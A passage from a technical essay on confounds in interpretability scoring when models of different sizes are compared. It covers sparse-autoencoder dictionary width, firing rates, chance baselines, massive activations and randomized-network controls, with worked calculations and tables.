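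The dictionary came from non-negative matrix factorization, a simpler relative of the sparse autoencoder. The method takes a table A of every neuron's activation on every image and approximates it as closely as possible by the product ZDᵀ, where Z and D are smaller tables with no negative numbers. Each column of D is a direction, meaning a weighted combination of neurons, and Z gives how strongly each image uses each direction.

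Participants found the dictionary's directions easier to understand than neurons, especially in deeper layers. ResNet-50 was more interpretable than VGG16 when participants judged directions, but this difference was hidden when they judged neurons. The team attributes this to greater superposition in ResNet-50. If, for example, ResNet-50's features scored six points higher for clarity than VGG16's, but superposition lowered its neurons' scores by ten points and VGG16's by only four, the two networks' neurons would score the same.

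These networks have different architectures, so the result doesn't show the effect of size. But a larger model could easily have both clearer features and more superposition, and a neuron test would then hide the improvement in the same way.

To measure how spread out each direction was, Colin and colleagues used an index that runs from 0, when a direction uses all neurons equally, to 1, when it uses a single neuron. For a direction d in a layer of p neurons, the index is

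(√p − ‖d‖₁/‖d‖₂) / (√p − 1),

where ‖d‖₁ is the sum of the direction's entries and ‖d‖₂ is the square root of the sum of their squares. For a direction that uses m neurons equally, the ratio of the two is √m. This index needs care in a study of size, because it depends on the width of the layer. A direction spread equally over 25 neurons scores 0.56 in a layer of 100 neurons and 0.96 in a layer of 10,000. Someone who reads a neuron faces the same mixing in both cases, but the wider layer appears to have almost none.

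Dictionaries don't always have an advantage, either. Zimmermann and colleagues used their machine score to compare original layers of image models with two kinds of sparse autoencoder and found no systematic difference. They called this analysis exploratory, and it used a different judge and different dictionaries from the human experiments, so the two results may not conflict.

### How wide should each model's dictionary be?

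Replacing neurons with SAE features does not remove the confound of differing unit counts, because the researcher chooses the dictionary width and has to decide whether a larger model should get a larger dictionary.

In their later study of vision transformers, Colin and colleagues used ten SAE features per dimension of the layer, which gave 3,840 features for ViT-S and 7,680 for ViT-B. In both models, exactly 38 features were active for each image patch, which is 1.0% of the total for ViT-S and 0.5% for ViT-B. The average feature therefore fired half as often in the larger model, which can itself affect scores.

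The team could have given both models 3,840 features. The active share would then have been equal, but ViT-B's dictionary would have had only five features for each dimension of its layer, and might have had to merge things that ViT-S's dictionary kept apart. Another option is to choose widths at which the autoencoders reconstruct both models' activations equally well. The rule of ten happened to do this, as the autoencoders explained 71.5% of the variation in both models. Even so, ViT-B's dictionary was more reliable. In the second round of autoencoders, 80% of ViT-B's features had a close match, compared with 65% of ViT-S's, so more than a third of the small model's features depended on the training run.

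Experiments on a single model show the effect of dictionary size when model size stays the same. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on one layer of the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. They found a systematic relationship between a concept's rarity and the dictionary size needed to have a feature for it. But the share of dead features, which never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens, rose from 2% to 35% and then to 65%. By these figures, the number of live features grew from about 1 million to 12 million, while their share of the dictionary fell from 98% to 35%.

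Even live features may not add new concepts. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, modeled an autoencoder as dividing a fixed number of dictionary entries among the features in a model's activations. If every feature is either present or absent, each needs only one entry. The autoencoder then does best by covering the most common features first, and a dictionary ten times as wide covers ten times as many features.

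Some features, however, have more than one dimension, such as position around a circle. An autoencoder can cover the circle with a few entries that each respond to a wide arc, or with dozens that each respond to a narrow one. Narrower arcs slightly reduce its training loss, so it may use new entries to divide a common feature more finely instead of finding a rare one.

Whether a wider dictionary uses its extra entries to slice common features more finely or to find new ones depends on two rates. In the model, the i-th most common feature occurs with a frequency proportional to i^(−(1+α)), and the loss on a feature with n entries is proportional to n^(−β). When β is small, the gains from further slicing fade slowly. If β is smaller than α, the number of distinct features found grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)), where N is the dictionary width. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the exponent is 0.75, so a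 dictionary ten times as wide finds only 5.6 times as many features. In one simulation, where only the most common feature could be sliced, a dictionary with 100 million entries found 3 million features.

Michaud and colleagues don't know whether real autoencoders behave like this, because nobody has measured α or β for a real network. When they trained autoencoders on artificial features that varied in strength as well as position, slicing the features more finely soon stopped helping. The problem may be minor if real features are similar. Otherwise, a researcher who widens the dictionary along with the model could mistake finer slices of old features for new ones.

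The effect of dictionary width on interpretability depends on how interpretability is scored. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, note that wider dictionaries usually have more interpretable features by the standard automated test. They measured a feature's sensitivity, which is how often it fires on new text that a language model wrote to resemble passages that activate it. In dictionaries for one layer of Gemma 2 2B, average sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 at a width of about 65,000 to 0.85–0.87 at about one million. It also fell with width in all seven kinds of autoencoder they tested.

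One known cause of low sensitivity is *feature absorption*, in which a specific feature fires in place of a broader one on some inputs. An autoencoder with features for mathematics and algebra can keep fewer features active by leaving the mathematics feature off whenever the algebra feature is on. A person reading the passages that activate the mathematics feature will find it easy to describe and may not notice that algebra is missing. Tian and colleagues found that 82 of the 1,347 features with automated interpretability scores of at least 0.9 fired on half or fewer of the new passages.

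The results also cover a smaller share of the features in wider dictionaries. The researchers excluded features that fired too rarely or did not respond reliably to shortened passages, which removed 51% of features at the smaller width and 79% at the larger. If these rates hold for the whole dictionaries, roughly 32,000 features pass at the smaller width and 210,000 at the larger. The decline in sensitivity remained after the researchers controlled for how often features fire.

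These experiments all used Gemma 2 2B and changed only the dictionary. A study that used a 65,000-feature dictionary for a small model and a million-feature one for a large model could therefore find lower sensitivity in the large model even if the models themselves didn't differ. Using the same width for both wouldn't necessarily be fairer, because if the larger model has more features, its dictionary would leave more of them out. Training dictionaries of several widths on each model would at least show whether the models' ranking depends on width.

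### If most neurons are already clean

Cammarata argues that neurons are good units, which would remove much of this trouble because a model has a definite number of them. Each neuron has two poles, one for positive activations and one for negative. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, an estimated 90% of poles had one main job and about 7% had two related jobs, leaving 2–4% not yet understood. Cammarata reports similar results in models with up to trillions of parameters, and adds that the exact percentage depends on how weak an activation one counts and what one regards as a single thing.

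OpenAI's 2023 project, which Cammarata started, found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. This doesn't show a trend with model size, because the tools and the definition of success changed along with the models. If the share of clean poles is the same at every size, the number of poles that nobody understands grows in proportion to the model's size.

Shone and Dunlap looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what makes them fire. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This count would miss a neuron that contributed one concept in some passages and an unrelated one in others, although a person would still struggle to write a single description of it. Tigges and colleagues found that most neurons in their model have either one role or one that matters far more than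 the rest, but some are genuinely polysemantic.

Counting poles instead of neurons changes the fraction of units that are clean as well as the number of units. Suppose a model has 1,000 neurons, and 1,800 of their 2,000 poles are clean. If the other 200 poles all belong to different neurons, 800 neurons are clean on both sides; if they come in pairs, 900 are. But a neuron with two clean poles may still represent two unrelated features, one for each sign, so it would count as two clean poles but one polysemantic neuron. Far fewer than 80% of neurons could therefore represent a single feature even when 90% of poles are clean.

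A neuron's negative pole can affect the model's output. The neuron that Shone and Dunlap found promoting the word "John" does so only through its negative activations. In recent models with gated MLPs, a neuron's activation is the product of two numbers and can be strongly positive or strongly negative. In a network that uses ReLU, the activation is never negative, so each neuron has only one pole. A researcher who counts each pole as a unit would therefore count one unit per neuron in an older, smaller ReLU model and two in a newer, larger gated one. Counting only positive activations would give both models one unit per neuron, but it would leave out part of what the larger model's neurons do.

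## How do sparsity and activation patterns change the difficulty of the test?

Even after a researcher has decided which units to count, one model's units may be harder to test than another's. Units in one model might fire on one token in twenty, and units in the other on one in a thousand. Larger models may have more units that rarely fire, because they can represent rarer features. Some interpretability scores drop as firing rate drops, even when the explanations are equally good.

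### How firing rate moves a correlation

To see this, treat a unit as either on (1) or off (0) at each token, and let the judge predict 1 or 0. The unit's firing rate is p. Using the explanation, the judge catches a share t of the tokens on which the unit fires, and wrongly predicts firing on a share f of the silent ones. The judge therefore predicts firing at the rate

q = tp + f(1 − p).

On a share tp of all tokens, the unit fires and the judge predicts it. If firing and prediction were unrelated, this share would be pq. The covariance is the difference, tp − pq, which simplifies to (t − f)p(1 − p). Dividing by the two standard deviations, √(p(1 − p)) and √(q(1 − q)), gives the correlation:

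r = (t − f) · √[p(1 − p) / (q(1 − q))].

The table shows what happens when t is 0.8 and f is 0.01 throughout.

| Firing rate | Predicted firings that are right | Correlation on ordinary text | Correlation if half the tokens are active |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 81% | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 1% | 45% | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| 0.5% | 29% | 0.48 | 0.80 |
| 0.1% | 7% | 0.24 | 0.80 |

In 100,000 tokens, a unit with a firing rate of 5% fires 5,000 times. The judge correctly identifies 4,000 of these and raises 950 false alarms. A unit with a firing rate of 0.1% fires only 100 times. The judge correctly identifies 80 of these but raises 999 false alarms, because it can wrongly flag any of the 99,900 tokens on which the unit is silent.

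Such differences occur in practice. The average feature in Colin and colleagues' dictionaries had a firing rate of 1.0% for ViT-S and 0.5% for ViT-B. They didn't score features by correlation, but with the error rates above, a study that did would report correlations of 0.59 for ViT-S and 0.48 for ViT-B.

The drop depends on the false-alarm rate f staying the same, but an explanation that names something rare may also cause fewer false alarms. If f fell in proportion to the firing rate, from 1% at the top of the table to 0.02% at the bottom, the correlation would stay near 0.80. If f does stay the same, the low score is accurate, because anyone who used the explanation to find the rarest unit's firings in ordinary text would be wrong 93% of the time. The score becomes misleading when a researcher takes it as evidence that the unit's meaning is less clear.

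### Adding top-activating text

Units that fire rarely are also hard to sample. Cunningham and colleagues scored each feature on 640 tokens. A unit that fires on 0.1% of tokens fires an average of 0.64 times in a sample of that size. If firings are independent, more than half of random samples contain none, and the correlation is undefined for those samples.

They therefore followed Bills and colleagues in using *top-and-random scoring*, in which half of the text fragments contain very strong activations and the other half are random. Atkinson and Feucht give a second reason for the method. A polysemantic neuron may have no simple explanation for everything it does, but researchers can still test an explanation of its strongest responses.

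Mixing top and random fragments makes the test easier. Activations are usually large in the top fragments and small in the random ones, so a judge can earn much of the score just by recognizing the right sort of passage. Cunningham and colleagues checked this by rescoring their features on random fragments alone. The scores were significantly lower, but SAE features still did better than the alternatives, especially in early layers.

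They also warned that small random samples underestimate the true correlation for sparse features, because these features are mostly silent and the samples are likely to miss their occasional large activations. The SAE features fired less often than the alternatives, so the random-only test probably understated their advantage. It would similarly understate the interpretability of a larger model with rarer features.

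Top-and-random scoring doesn't fully remove the difference between common and rare units. Cunningham and colleagues took the 20 fragments with the highest activations out of 50,000. Those 20 are the top 0.4% of active fragments for a feature active in 5,000, but the top half for a feature active in only 40, so the explainer sees a much broader range of the rare feature's activations. Theyskipped features active in fewer than 20 fragments, so a model with many very rare features is scored only on its more common ones.

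The shape of a feature's activations seems to matter little within one set of dictionaries. Top-and-random scores had a correlation of about 0.2 with how lopsided the activations were, which accounts for about 4% of the variation in scores.

### Balanced samples and matched firing rates

Another remedy is to test every unit on equal numbers of active and silent inputs. Every unit then has a firing rate of 50% in the sample, so the correlation no longer depends on how often the unit normally fires, as the last column of the table shows.

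But a balanced sample makes the correlation less sensitive to false alarms. Suppose a better explanation of the rarest unit cuts f from 1% to 0.1%. The correlation then rises from 0.24 to 0.60 on ordinary text, but only from 0.80 to 0.82 on a balanced sample.

The result also depends on which silent inputs the researcher picks. If one of Cammarata's neurons responds to a specific car but its explanation is just "cars", a judge using that explanation can almost perfectly distinguish the images that activate the neuron from random silent images, because few random images show a car. The judge will do no better than chance when the silent images show other cars.

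In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) measured how the choice of silent passages affects AUROC for SAE features in language models. AUROC is the probability that the judge ranks a random active passage above a random silent one, so guessing gives 0.5. For 100 randomly chosen features of Gemma 2 9B, the average was 0.83 with random silent passages and 0.68 with silent passages that activated a similar feature. If a larger model makes finer distinctions, vague explanations of its units will score too high on a balanced test with random silent inputs.

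A researcher can also compare only units with similar firing rates. Suppose 80% of a small model's units fire on 5% of tokens and 20% fire on 0.1%, while in a large model these proportions are reversed. With the error rates from the table, the average correlation is 0.68 for the small model and 0.35 for the large one, even though units with the same firing rate score the same in both models.

Matching units by firing rate leaves out those with no counterpart in the other model, which may be the units that the larger model added. If model size affects interpretability partly through firing rate, matching also removes that part of the effect. Firing rate can also depend on the researcher's choices. Many neurons' activations are never exactly zero, so the researcher has to choose a threshold above which a neuron counts as active. An SAE feature's firing rate depends on the dictionary width and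 the number of features allowed per input.

### Weaker activations

The forced-choice task always pairs one strong image with one weak one, so it avoids the false-alarm problem. Its difficulty depends on how strongly the strong image activates the unit. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated their 2023 experiment on two versions of ResNet-50, one trained on ImageNet and one with CLIP. They kept the same reference images but took the strong query images from the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile of each unit's activations, and the weak ones from the opposite end.

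With photographs as references, accuracy dropped sharply at the 99th percentile and kept falling as the queries became less extreme. With synthetic references, it was already close to chance at the 99th percentile. This first step is large in rank, although Zimmermann and colleagues call it a slight increase in difficulty. The strong queries in the easy version ranked between 181st and 200th out of about 1.28 million images, while the 99th percentile is at about rank 12,800.

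A unit's score on the easy task was not strongly related to how far its score fell on the harder one. The units that were clearest at their most extreme activations weren't necessarily the clearest at less extreme ones, so a ranking of models might also change with difficulty.

Weaker queries would be unfair if they came from a separate cluster of activations with a different meaning. Zimmermann and colleagues plotted the activations of 15 GoogLeNet units and found a single peak with smoothly thinning tails. This is only partly reassuring, because GoogLeNet wasn't one of the two networks in the experiment and activations from different features can still form a smooth distribution. In the toy network of Elhage and colleagues, for example, a neuron could respond strongly to one feature and weakly to two others.

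Using the same percentile for two models doesn't make the task equally hard. Consider two units whose activations are never negative, one active on 20% of images and the other on 2%. At the 95th percentile, the common unit's query image produces a higher activation than three quarters of the images that activate that unit. For the rare unit, neither this query nor the weak one produces any activation, so participants can only guess. If the larger model has more rare units, its score will fall faster as the task gets harder, even if its units are just as clear when active.

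The test's difficulty also depends on the shape of the unit's activation distribution. If the activations follow a bell curve around zero, an image at the 99th percentile activates the unit about half as strongly as the top image out of 1.28 million. If the share of images above a given activation is inversely proportional to the square of that activation, the 99th percentile is under 1% of the maximum.

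Ranking only the inputs that activate a unit avoids silent queries. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, did this for SmolLM2, a 135-million-parameter language model. They divided each SAE feature's activating passages into ten groups by activation strength. In each trial, a person or a language model saw four passages from one group and one passage that did not activate the feature, and had to pick out this "intruder". Random guessing would be correct 20% of the time.

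Paulo and Belrose did the human trials themselves. They averaged 65% across 56 features, and 78% on the strongest groups. The clearest features stayed above 75% even in the weakest groups, while the others declined more steeply. The drop is less steep than in the image experiment, but the tests differ. Paulo and Belrose used four example passages that were equally weak, whereas Zimmermann and colleagues paired weaker queries with references from the extreme of the activation range.

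In another version, all five passages activated the feature, but the intruder came from a group with a different activation strength. When four passages came from the strongest group and the intruder from the weakest, Llama 3.1 70B found the intruder 51% of the time. If most features had one meaning and were either on or off, the result should have been near 20%. Strong and weak activations therefore often occur in recognizably different text, and a score averaged over all activation strengths can differ from a score based only on the strongest ones. The experiment covers only one small model, so it can't show whether this difference changes with model size.

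### Rare firing and focused firing

Firing rate might also affect how easy a unit is to understand, apart from its effect on the score. Zimmermann and colleagues expected units that rarely fire to be easier to understand, because they should respond to something specific. However, they found no meaningful relationship between a unit's score and either the average share of its activation map that was inactive or the number of images on which the whole map was inactive.

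This is consistent with the calculation above. Every forced-choice trial contains one strongly activating image, however rarely the unit fires, so rarity does not directly lower the score.

In 2026, Colin and colleagues found a strong association with a different kind of sparsity, *locality*, which is how far a feature's activation is confined to a small part of an image. A feature for blue underwater scenes could be rare but fill the whole image, while one for eyes could be common but cover only a small spot.

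They measured locality with the index that Colin's earlier team had used for neurons, applied here to the pixels of a heatmap. A value of 1 means that a single pixel has all the activation. Across the six vision transformers, average locality had a rank correlation of 0.91 with localizability, 0.99 with the plausibility of participants' descriptions and 0.82 with agreement between participants.

The scoring rule probably didn't create the link with localizability, because guessing doesn't raise the scores of local features. For a very local feature, a random click usually lands where activation is below the image's average and scores less than 50.

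Another result from Zimmermann and colleagues is harder to reconcile with this. They tested whether units were easier to understand when their activation map had high local contrast, which is closer to what Colin and colleagues measured, and found correlations between −0.24 and 0.14 within the convolutional networks.

Both results can hold because one compares units within a model and the other compares averages across models. If one model's features are all more local than another's and also clearer for some other reason, average locality and average clarity will correlate across the models even if locality doesn't affect clarity within either one. The tasks also differ because only localizability depends on finding where in an image a feature is active. Colin and colleagues also excluded features active on more than 10% of patches.

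I would therefore treat locality as a promising but unproven explanation for differences between models. The comparison covers only six models, and a second measure, how well the heatmaps compress, was significantly related only to agreement between participants. Five of the six models are also the same size, so they provide very little evidence about whether locality changes with scale.

### Massive activations

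Some activation patterns affect the dictionary before anyone scores a feature. Many language models produce *massive activations*, which are extremely large values in a few dimensions at a few token positions, often the first. Delisle and Tan found that 70–99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten such models lay along a single direction, the first principal component.

Their standard autoencoders kept the 64 strongest features for each token and did not penalize their strength. Such an autoencoder can reconstruct the dominant direction equally well with one feature that points along it or with several that point only partly along it, as long as their other components cancel out. Each training run tends to produce a different set. Removing one feature from the set breaks the cancellation and damages the model's predictions, so these features appear very important. In GPT-2, 47 of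 the 50 most important features had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 random features.

To correct this, Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction before training the autoencoder and added it back afterwards. The table shows how explanation scores (AUROC) changed for the 100 most important features and includes uncorrected scores for 100 random features.

| Model | Variance along the dominant direction | Top 50 features found again in another run | Score of important features, before and after correction | Score of random features |
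|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 93% | 13% | 0.57 → 0.74 | 0.72 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 96% | 6% | 0.55 → 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 96% | 4% | 0.57 → 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97% | 40% | 0.84 → 0.74 | 0.82 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 78% | 87% | 0.80 → 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 69% | 92% | 0.76 → 0.77 | 0.83 |

The important features of Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.27 higher than those of Pythia 6.9B, a model of similar size, before the correction and slightly lower after it. The Llama features that reconstruct the dominant direction fire almost only on the first token, which may have made them unusually easy to describe. The correction changed random features' scores much less, by at most about 0.03 in these models.

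The problem grows with model size in the Pythia family, where the share of important features found again in another run falls from 47.5% in the 70-million-parameter model to 4% in the largest. This pattern doesn't hold across families, since the share is only 5.5% in GPT-2, a small model, and 38% in Llama 3.1 70B. The share is much more closely related to how dominant the single direction is, with a correlation of −0.93 across the models. The problem also depends on the autoencoder, and a type that penalizes the strength of its features largely avoids it.

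Massive activations also undermine matching two models' dictionaries by how well they reconstruct activations. Delisle and Tan found that the autoencoder reconstructs the dominant direction almost perfectly, so nearly all of its error lies elsewhere. If two models' autoencoders each explain 99% of the total variance, an autoencoder misses a third of the variance outside the dominant direction when that direction holds 97% of the total, but only about 3% when it holds 70%. In Qwen 2.5 7B, an autoencoder that explained 99.96% of the total variance missed 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction.

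In the Pythia models, too, whether scores rise with model size can depend on which features are tested. Random features became easier to explain as the models grew, with scores rising from 0.72 to 0.77 to 0.81, and scores also rose when the explainer and judge swapped roles. The uncorrected scores of the most important features did not rise in this way. These results come from one autoencoder per model, and the two Gemma models show no clear rise for random features.

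The scoring method could also reverse the Pythia trend. The dictionaries grew with the models, but the number of active features per token stayed at about 64, so the average firing rate fell from 2.1% in the 160-million-parameter model to 0.4% in the largest. AUROC doesn't depend directly on firing rate, but with the error rates used at the start of this section, a correlation on ordinary text would have fallen from 0.70 to about 0.43 over the same drop in firing rate.

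## Is chance performance the same for every model?

Colin and colleagues measured chance performance in the forced-choice task for two image models, ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/32, and found that the two baselines differed and that neither was 50%. Zimmermann and colleagues had used a 50% baseline for these two models and seven others in 2023, because someone who guesses should be right half the time, whichever model the unit comes from.

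### Choosing by elimination

For this test, Colin and colleagues replaced the strongly activating references with uninformative ones, ranked about 25,000th out of 50,000 for each unit. On ResNet-50, 62 participants chose correctly in 60.0% of 2,480 trials (95% confidence interval 58.1–62.0%). On ViT-B/32, 46 participants chose correctly in 53.6% of 1,840 trials (51.3–55.9%). These intervals are probably too narrow, because they treat each participant's 40 trials as independent. But the 6.4-point gap is about four times its standard error under that assumption, so it is unlikely to be only noise.

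One of the team's example trials suggests that participants worked by elimination. The weakly activating references show that the unit is not a corn detector, so a participant can reject the query that resembles them and pick the other one without knowing what the unit does respond to. Participants in the experiment by Borowski and colleagues scored close to chance when they saw no references, so a general preference for one kind of image probably doesn't explain the result. The mid-ranked images might still have helped a little, in which case 60.0% and 53.6% are slightly higher than participants could score by elimination alone.

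The baselines may differ because the weakly activating images are more informative for some units than for others. Some units can take large negative values, and the images with the lowest values may have something in common, such as all showing corn. Other units never go below zero. If thousands of images tie at zero, the choice of weakly activating references is arbitrary, and participants can't use them to rule anything out. Two models with different proportions of these two kinds of units would have different baselines. Nobody has tested this explanation on the two networks.

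### Correcting the two scores

In the original experiment, participants scored 83% on ResNet-50 and 80% on ViT-B/32. Colin and colleagues subtracted each model's new baseline, which left 23.0 points for ResNet-50 and 26.4 for ViT-B/32, and concluded that the ranking reverses.

However, subtracting each model's baseline from its score favors the model with the lower baseline. If participants had answered every question correctly for both networks, ViT-B/32 would have scored 46.4 points above its baseline and ResNet-50 only 40.

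A common alternative is to divide by the room left above the baseline. Suppose participants understand a share k of the units and always get those right, and fall back on elimination for the rest, succeeding with probability b. Their score is then s = k + (1 − k)b, so

k = (s − b) / (1 − b).

This gives 0.575 for ResNet-50 and 0.569 for ViT-B/32, which is almost a tie.

Participants might instead weigh both sets of references in every trial. In signal detection theory, a standard model of such choices, two independent and noisy sources of evidence combine according to

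z(s)² = z(b)² + z(u)²,

where u is the accuracy that the strongly activating references would give on their own, and z converts an accuracy into standard deviations of a bell curve. Solving for u gives 82% for ResNet-50 and 80% for ViT-B/32. On this model elimination adds very little, because the strong references provide much better evidence.

| Correction | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/32 | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
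| None | 83% | 80% | ResNet-50 |
| Subtract the baseline | 23.0 points | 26.4 points | ViT-B/32 |
| Divide by the room above it | 0.575 | 0.569 | Nearly tied |
| Combine two sources of evidence | 82% | 80% | ResNet-50 |

The data aren't enough to determine which row is right. Rounding alone could reverse the order of the two nearly tied networks, since a true score of 82.5% for ResNet-50 would lower its corrected score from 0.575 to 0.563. Varying each baseline across its confidence interval moves both networks' corrected scores from about 0.55 to 0.59. The scores and baselines also come from different experiments, so any difference between the two groups of participants affects every correction. Colin and colleagues are right that raw scores with different baselines aren't directly comparable, but their evidence doesn't establish that ViT-B/32 is the more interpretable network. Showing participants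 only the strongly activating references would measure u directly.

### Knowing what a unit does not respond to

It may be wrong to count elimination against a unit, because someone who knows that corn makes a unit's value very low knows something about the unit. If the score is meant to measure how well people can predict a unit over its whole range, it should include this knowledge. This is especially important for units whose negative values affect the model's output.

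The forced-choice task makes knowing what doesn't activate a unit look more useful than it usually is, because the wrong query is always one of the images that activate the unit least. Suppose a unit responds strongly to 1% of all images, and 0.1% of images show corn, none of which activate it. Someone looking for images that activate the unit can skip the corn, which raises the chance that the next image activates it from 1% to 1.001%. In a forced-choice trial where the wrong query shows corn, the same knowledge raises accuracy from 50% to 100%. A study that measures whether people know what activates a unit should keep elimination from raising the score.

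### A score anchored to the average activation

Colin and colleagues kept it out of their own experiment by dropping the second query. In the clicking task, participants see only one new image, so there is no wrong image to rule out. The team scores the click against a heatmap of the feature's activation. Let p be the share of pixels whose activation is no higher than at the click, and let m be the same share for the image's average activation. The score is

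s = 0.5 · p / m, if p is below m, and

s = 0.5 + 0.5 · (p − m) / (1 − m), otherwise.

Suppose a participant clicks on a spot where activation is higher than in 95% of the image. For a diffuse feature, the fraction of pixels below the average, m, might be 0.5, and the click scores 0.95. For a very local feature, m might be 0.9, and the same click scores only 0.75 because it ranks halfway up the 10% of pixels above the average.

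Under the formula, the coldest pixel scores about 0, the average activation scores 0.5 and the hottest pixel scores 1 for every feature. The team calls 0.5 chance, but the expected score of a random click is 0.75 − m/2, which is 0.50 for the diffuse feature and 0.30 for the local one. Models with more local features did better in this experiment, so measuring from the expected random score instead of 0.5 would probably have widened their lead.

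People who don't understand a feature are unlikely to click at random, and many would click on the main object. This habit would produce high scores for a model whose features usually respond to the main object, and low scores for one whose features respond to backgrounds. The formula can't correct for this difference. Researchers could measure the score this habit produces for each model by giving participants the explanation of a different feature and scoring their clicks as usual.

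The team applied no such correction to its plausibility scores, which measure how well a written description matches a feature's images. It used the same baseline, 0.19, for all six models. This is the average match between a description and images from a different feature. If most of one model's features respond to dogs, a description of one feature will fit the images for another quite well, and that model's baseline will be higher. The models' scores range from 0.253 to 0.274, so a difference of 0.02 between two models' baselines would be about as large as the whole range.

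### Chance levels for an AI judge

The baseline for an AI judge also depends on the test. In *SAEBench*, a collection of tests for sparse autoencoders, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) gave the judge an explanation of a feature and 14 passages. Four were chosen because they activate the feature, and ten were random. If the feature is inactive in all ten random passages, a judge that always answers "inactive" is right 71% of the time. If the feature fires on each token independently with probability 0.1%, about 12% of random 128-token passages contain a firing, and the same judge is right about 63% of the time. Two models whose features have different firing rates can therefore have different baselines on the same test.

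*Sparse Transformer* (2026) compares ordinary (dense) language models with one that allows only a few neurons to be active at once. It used ten active and ten silent passages per neuron, so nominal chance is 0.5. The smallest dense model scored 0.565, a dense model that predicts text as well as the sparse one scored 0.605, and a dense model as wide as the sparse one scored 0.667. The sparse model scored 0.866.

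*Sparse Transformer* describes the rise from 0.605 to 0.866 as a 43% improvement, which is correct for the raw scores. If chance is 0.5, the sparse model's 0.866 is 3.5 times as far above chance as 0.605 is. If a judge with an irrelevant explanation could score 0.55, perhaps by noticing that some passages resemble each other, the ratio would be almost six. A small error in the baseline can change this ratio a lot when one of the scores is close to the baseline.

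### Networks that have learned nothing

Even with an accurate chance level, a high score doesn't show that a unit reflects anything the model learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025, later presented as *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*) tested this by training sparse autoencoders on language models with random weights. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and compared five versions of each, which differ in their weights and token embeddings (the vectors that represent each token as it enters the model).

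| Version | Weights after the embeddings | Token embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Learned | Learned |
| Step 0 | As they were before training | As they were before training |
| Re-randomized, including embeddings | Random, with the trained weights' mean and variance | Random, with the trained embeddings' mean and variance |
| Re-randomized, excluding embeddings | Random, with the trained weights' mean and variance | Learned |
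| Control | Learned | New random noise each time a token appears |

For each autoencoder, Llama 3.1 70B generated explanations for 100 randomly chosen features. In the main test, it then received passages with certain tokens marked and predicted whether the marks showed where the feature was active. The score is AUROC, for which random guessing gives 0.5.

Heap and colleagues plot the average scores for each layer. In many settings, all three randomized versions scored about as well as the trained model and much closer to it than to the control. They report that this holds across model sizes and layers, although the trained version of the largest model seemed to score worse in its later layers. Among the randomly sampled features they list for the largest model, sixteen from the trained version scored between 0.63 and 0.99, with an average of 0.85, and examples from the control's early layers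 scored between 0.46 and 0.57.

A random network can score well because it still receives meaningful text. In every version except the control, a given token always enters the network as the same vector. Suppose the input is x = Dz, where z is a list of features, most of them zero, and the columns of D are their directions. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z, which has the same features in new directions. An autoencoder can find them as easily as before. Real networks also contain nonlinear functions, and the team's small simulations suggest that a random network may even make its input look sparser. The team leaves open whether this effect matters more than the preservation of features already in the input.

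The features that survive are mostly simple. One feature in layer 24 of a re-randomized model fired on the word "tasks" in each of its top three passages. To measure simplicity, Heap and colleagues calculated how widely each feature's activation is spread over different tokens. The spread grew in later layers of the trained models but stayed low in the randomized models. The trained models also had features that responded to many different tokens and were still easy to explain. One, which responded to parts of people's surnames, scored 0.90.

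The most troubling result for comparisons of model size is that scores rose with size in every version except the control. A researcher could therefore find that larger models have more interpretable features even if none of the models had learned anything. Delisle and Tan found a similar rise for randomly chosen features in three trained Pythia models, and part of that rise may also be unrelated to training.

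The reason for the rise in scores is unknown. Heap and colleagues suspect the dictionaries, which were 64 times as wide as the layer and so grew with the model. A larger dictionary can have more specific features, which may be easier to recognize. But scores stayed similar when they cut the dictionary for the one-billion-parameter model to 1/32 of its width and allowed 4 active features per token instead of 32, which gives this explanation little support.

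Untrained image models can also score above chance, as the untrained ResNet-50 did in the 2024 study by Zimmermann and colleagues. They followed only one network through training, so the experiment doesn't show whether an untrained model's score changes with its size.

### Subtracting a random network's score

One remedy is to score a randomized copy of each model and subtract that score from the trained model's. In a hypothetical example, a small model scores 0.75 and its randomized copy 0.65, while a large model scores 0.85 and its copy 0.80. The raw score rises by 0.10 with size, but the difference between trained and randomized models falls from 0.10 to 0.05.

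Subtracting the random copy's average score from the trained model's removes whatever the architecture, text, dictionary width, explainer and judge would produce without training, provided these affect both copies equally. The difference measures how much training changes the average score, but not how much the model has learned or what share of its features are learned. Suppose half of a trained model's features respond to single words and score 0.95, and the other half respond to abstract themes and score 0.75, for an average of 0.85. If its random copy has only single-word features and they average 0.90, the difference is −0.05, even though only the trained model represents any themes.

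The result also depends on how the researcher randomizes the model. Heap and colleagues found that re-randomized models resembled trained ones more closely than step-0 models did on several measures of autoencoder quality, possibly because re-randomizing preserves the magnitude of the trained weights. If training changes that magnitude more in large models than in small ones, the two methods could give different trends across model sizes.

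Other researchers responded that the similar scores reflect a weakness of the test more than of the autoencoders. In the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, one commenter argued that features for single words are the easiest to explain and so inflate a random network's score. The commenter also pointed out that Anthropic had run a similar test in 2023. In that test, Bricken and colleagues found many single-token features in a one-layer model with random weights, but they couldn't make much sense of the other features. They concluded that training creates richer structure than the text alone provides.

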